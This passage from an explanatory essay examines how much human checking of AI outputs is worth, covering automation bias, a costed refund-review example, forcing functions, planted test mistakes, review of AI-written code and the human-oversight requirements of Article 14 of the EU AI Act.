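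The 35% is more relevant to the question, but it is hard to see how a senior manager could know it. Full understanding has no agreed definition, and engineers have always released some code that only its author understood. The survey's closest finding to automation bias is that 93% of the leaders said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. If that is accurate, people followed a confident and false explanation, which is a commission error. A single case in a company was enough for a yes, so the figure doesn't show how often this happened.

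### When people rely too much

The evidence for over-reliance is strongest when people have to approve a long series of similar items, nearly all of them fine, and nothing visible marks a bad one. Permission prompts fit this description, as do security flaws, which are even harder to see. The mammogram experiment also shows that a suggested answer can mislead even experts who are looking carefully at a case.

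People are much more critical of an output when they can compare it with their own idea of what they want. That is probably why they reject so many plans and object to so many finished turns. Engineers do not always accept what AI gives them, but nobody has measured what they miss, so it is unclear how well they check in these cases.

There is less evidence that engineers rely on AI too little. Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, partly because of a comparison between two figures. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures measure different things, since an agent may finish five hours of human work in much less time. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to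 leave an agent unsupervised.

Anthropic's staff are a better example of people relying on a tool more as it improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Someone who still intervened as often after such an improvement might be wasting time. A junior developer who avoids AI wherever they can't check its output may also miss some correct answers, but they can't tell which answers are correct, so their caution is sensible.

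The refund clerk's job looks much more like approving commands than approving plans. The requests are short and similar, 96% of the component's answers are right, and a wrong refund goes through as smoothly as a right one. If the clerk caught mistakes only as often as Anthropic's testers did, the clerk would stop 54 of the 400 daily mistakes and approve the other 346. Refund decisions are easier to read than shell commands, and checking them is the clerk's main task, so the clerk may catch many more. The shop can find out only by measuring how many mistakes the clerk catches, because the clerk's approval rate won't show this.

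## How should human checking be arranged, and when is it worth its cost?

A check is worth its cost when the chance that the output is wrong, times the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, times the loss from a mistake, exceeds the cost of the check. The refund component gets 4% of requests wrong and each mistake loses $50, so mistakes cost an average of $2 per request. A check costs $1.50, so checking every request is worthwhile only if the clerk catches more than 75% of the mistakes (1.50/2).

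Suppose the clerk catches 60% of mistakes. Checking every output stops 240 mistakes a day, which saves $12,000 but costs $15,000. The shop does much better if the clerk checks only the 760 outputs that the AI judge flags, because 280 of those are wrong.

| Outputs checked each day | Share wrong | Catch rate needed to break even | Result at a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 4% | 75% | $3,000 loss |
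| The 760 the judge flags | 37% | 8% | $7,260 gain |
| The 9,240 the judge passes | 1.3% | Impossible | $10,260 loss |

A clerk who caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, would still gain the shop about $760 a day by checking the flagged outputs. Checking the outputs the judge passes loses money even with a perfect clerk, because each check costs more than the 65 cents the shop can expect to lose on an unchecked output. These figures exclude the judge's fees and assume the clerk spots flagged mistakes as easily as any others.

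### How long to spend on each case

The catch rate also depends on how long the clerk looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a model from search theory, in which the chance of still not having found a mistake falls exponentially with time. If $1.50 of the clerk's time finds 60% of mistakes, another $1.50 finds 60% of the rest. The best amount to spend on a case is then

*k* ln(*qL*/*k*),

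where *q* is the chance of a mistake, *L* is the loss, and *k* is the average cost of finding a mistake that is there, here $1.64. If *qL* is less than *k*, the clerk shouldn't check at all.

The formula gives $3.96 for checking a flagged refund. At that price the clerk catches 91% of the mistakes, and the shop's daily gain rises from $7,260 to about $9,740. Without a judge, the best policy would be a brief 33-cent check of every request, which would catch 18% of the mistakes and gain about $350 a day. The shop should therefore give the clerk fewer cases and more time for each.

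In this model, making a component more accurate reduces checking time but not the share of mistakes that get through, until the component is accurate enough to leave unchecked. Trusting the component too much also costs more than trusting it too little. When mistakes are common enough to be worth checking for, believing they are ten times rarer than they are costs nearly five times as much as believing they are ten times more common. Lijo tested the effect of too much trust on an AI reviewer that compared figures in short reports with company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none before. Human reviewers may behave differently.

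### What the sum leaves out

An average of $50 per mistake can hide rare large losses. If one request in a million led to a $500,000 legal claim, the expected loss per request would rise from $2 to $2.50, and checking every request and catching 60% of mistakes would break even. At 10,000 requests a day, the shop would see such a claim about once in 100 days, so several months without one wouldn't rule out the risk. A spending cap is usually a cheaper protection against large payments than a clerk, but it doesn't prevent unlawful refusals.

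The clerk can also overturn correct decisions. If the clerk overturned 1% of them and each mistake cost $50, checking everything would add 96 mistakes and $4,800 in losses a day, while checking only the flagged outputs would add about five mistakes.

The judge misses 120 mistakes a day, which cost $6,000. A clerk who checks 200 random outputs from those the judge passed will find only two or three of these mistakes. Stopping them saves $100 to $150, so the $300 check fails the rule if its only purpose is to stop mistakes. But checking can also reveal what causes them. If the samples eventually show that 20 of the 120 come from counting the return period from the order date, fixing that fault saves $1,000 a day.

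Reviewers learn from checking, too. A clerk who sees only disputed refunds may lose touch with ordinary ones, and the shop will need that knowledge when the component breaks down and every request goes to clerks. In software, code review spreads knowledge of a system through a team. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that some programmers fear losing this understanding as agents write more of the code. This knowledge is hard to put a price on, so it can easily be left out of a budget.

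### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists in medicine and aviation as older examples. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps with AI suggestions. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

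One design made participants choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their choice. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these three designs, as a group, with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
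|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs helped a lot when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, so participants also rejected some good advice. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a 30-second wait.

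This trade-off is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong often enough. If the shop's clerk responded as these participants did, deciding first on every refund would raise accuracy by 19 points on the 4% of requests the AI gets wrong and lower it by 5 points on the 96% it gets right, so overall accuracy would fall by about 4 points. On the flagged refunds, where the AI is wrong 37% of the time, accuracy would rise by about 4 points. A clerk who knows the refund policy would probably reject good advice less often than people guessing at carbohydrates, but the shop should still start with the flagged cases.

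Forcing people to think doesn't always reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing steps failed to do so among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Automation bias may, however, be weaker at work than in online experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The mammogram experiment found a large effect on radiologists, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this pattern.

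### Making mistakes easier to see

Explanations often fail to help because reading one takes as much effort as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find the correct exit from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

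On small and medium mazes, drawing the AI's route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the route drawn. Writing the same route out as "left, up, right" was no better than giving no explanation. In a group of 15 people who saw the line turn blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer.

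Raising the bonus for a correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than drawing the route did in the same experiment. The reductions were 0.93 for the bonus and 2.47 for drawing the route, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model.

The AI in both sets of experiments was simulated, so better models don't make the results obsolete. These routes always exposed the error, but a real model's explanation may not. The shop can get a similar effect without the model's explanation by having ordinary code show the clerk the delivery date, the number of days since then and the relevant policy clause side by side. If that cut the cost of a check from $1.50 to 90 cents and the clerk still caught 60% of mistakes, checking everything would gain $3,000 a day instead of losing $3,000.

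Correcting a mistake should be easy too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If the clerk can approve a refund with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the clerk will probably approve some bad refunds to avoid the form.

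### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Highlighting can save time if it marks the right places. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers each repaired three faulty pieces of code from a 2022 model, with ten minutes per piece. One piece had no highlights. Another had highlights on the tokens to which the model had given low probabilities. The third had highlights on the tokens that earlier programmers had changed when repairing the same code.

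| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

The better highlights saved a statistically clear amount of time only when compared with the low-probability ones, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The low-probability highlights often fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", where the model could have continued in several acceptable ways. One participant ignored them as noise.

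A tool can't normally know what other programmers will change in code it has just written, so the better result shows what good highlighting could achieve, not what tools could do at the time. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) tries to predict those changes by learning from incorrect code paired with minimal repairs. Highlights also need to be tested for harm, since a reviewer may stop reading the rest of the code. In the 2023 experiment, removing only the highlighted "0" from one program made it pass the tests, but it still failed on an input the tests didn't cover.

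### Planting mistakes in the queue

The rule for when to check depends on the clerk's catch rate, and the most direct way to measure that is to put known mistakes in the queue. Planting 100 wrong decisions over a month would cost the shop $150 and measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The payment software must recognise the planted decisions and hold the money if the clerk approves them. They should be copies of real mistakes that once got through, because obvious ones, such as a $5,000 refund on a pair of socks, would make the catch rate look higher than it is.

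Planted mistakes might also keep reviewers alert. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans partly for this reason. There is much less evidence that this works for reviewing AI outputs. Anthropic's testers each saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from their results whether repeated tests improve attention. Lijo's reviewer was a language model, not a person. If the shop tries this, it should tell clerks that it plants mistakes, promptly show them which ones they missed, and compare their catch rates over several months.

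### What reviewers of AI-written code ask for

Programmers usually check each other's code by reviewing pull requests before merging them. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. The table shows the share who chose each answer.

| Answer | Written by a person | Written by AI |
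|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases is what most often satisfies them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often satisfies them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They run or inspect tests when the logic is complicated | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Unclear ownership makes them pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

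Reviewers said they used tests more on AI-written code than on human-written code, but were less willing to accept them as proof. These answers are consistent, because an agent that misinterprets a requirement can build the same error into both the code and its tests. Reviewers also wanted somebody to take responsibility. An explicit statement from a person who could explain and maintain the change was about twice as popular for AI-written code as for human-written code, but naming a maintainer was no more popular.

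These are accounts of what reviewers do, and the experimental evidence is less clear. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted or rejected code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The title of *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code with planted faults, likewise suggests that an AI label makes reviewers slower but doesn't make them look more closely. Keeping each change small may therefore help more than treating all AI-written code as suspect.

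### Who does the work

AI makes it easy to propose a change, but somebody still has to check whether it is good. In Rahman, Alam and colleagues' *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. One complained of changes that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour. Measuring only the author's time would miss the project's net loss of 50 minutes.

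Rahman and colleagues call this transferred work "reviewability debt". It builds up when a change looks finished but its author hasn't explained its purpose, limited its size, tested it properly or agreed to look after it. Many reviewers now refuse to start until the author has done more of this work. Two-thirds want the automated tests to pass first, 57% want a clear description, and 65% are more likely to postpone or skip a change if its description is vague and AI-generated.

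Passing the tests is often not enough for people to accept a code change. When a change claimed to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 52.3% of survey respondents were likely to accept it without further explanation if a human wrote it, but only 19.7% if an AI did. Part of that gap may come from the survey's design, since it always asked about the human version first and worded the two questions slightly differently. Wanting an explanation is still reasonable, because tests can miss a change in behaviour and the author can usually explain the purpose with less effort than a reviewer would need to work it out.

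Review records don't show clearly whether people are checking more or less. In a sample of public projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. In Amplifying's data for July and August 2026, 54.5% of such pull requests had no human reviewer. The samples differ, and the definitions of a review may differ too. In the Carnegie Mellon data, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests. Independent review is less common for agент pull requests than for human ones if that developer counts as the author, but more common if the developer counts as a reviewer.

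### Does anyone have to read the code?

In July 2026, Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, announced a strategy of not reading any code written by agents, which he argued was the only way to benefit from their productivity. Instead, the agents had to satisfy "extreme constraints", including several kinds of test, quality measures and mutation testing, in which software introduces faults into the code to check whether the tests detect them.

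*Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the statement and notes that Martin has since backed away from using this testing harness. The harness was proposed as a replacement for reading code, but backing away from it doesn't necessarily mean returning to reading every line. Seemann, also a programmer, first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then decided that this was a "knee-jerk reaction". Reviewers have always missed faults, and an automated process only has to do better than they do.

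Mutation testing strengthens this argument because it measures the share of deliberately introduced faults that the tests catch. If they detect 90 of 100, the team has a measured catch rate for its tests, which few teams have for their reviewers. Tests also don't become less reliable after 50 changes, as a tired reviewer might. But the introduced faults are usually small alterations to existing code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", so they don't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. Seemann, who favours writing tests before code, says the most common mistake in that method is leaving out a test.

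Someone who reads the code may notice that it never checks whether an order has already been refunded, and can explain the system when it fails. Seemann adds that a judge can't send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who approved the release. This liability gives that person good reason to want strong evidence, but it doesn't show that reading the code provides the best evidence, or make anyone better at finding faults.

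The rule for refunds also helps decide which code changes a programmer should read. Suppose reading a change costs $100 of a programmer's time, there is a 10% chance that it contains a fault the tests missed, and the reader would find such a fault half the time. Reading the change is worth the cost if the fault would cost more than $2,000. A payment routine probably meets that condition, and a chart on an internal dashboard probably doesn't. As tests improve, the 10% falls and less code is worth reading. Where one mistake could be ruinous, some code will still need to be read unless another safeguard limits the damage.

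Agarwal and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review. They argue that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises its reviews. Their sources are practitioners' opinions, so this is a theory that still needs testing.

### What Article 14 asks for

European law will require human oversight of some systems even when checking would not otherwise be worthwhile. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's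 risks, autonomy and context of use.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't specify how many reviewers are needed, how long they must spend on each case or what share of errors they must catch. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

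If a bank has one employee confirm 1,000 automated credit decisions in an eight-hour day, each decision gets about 29 seconds. The employee can reverse a decision but can't read a full application in that time, so this seems unlikely to count as effective oversight. Quick review would be easier to defend if software had already checked the routine facts, the screen made any conflict obvious, and the employee could take longer over doubtful cases. The bank would also want evidence from planted mistakes that employees catch errors at this speed.

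Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the shop's refund component. For systems it does cover, such as credit scoring, courts haven't yet decided how much attention a person must pay to oversee them "effectively". A log of 1,000 approvals wouldn't help the bank much in court, because it would look the same whether or not the employee had read the applications.
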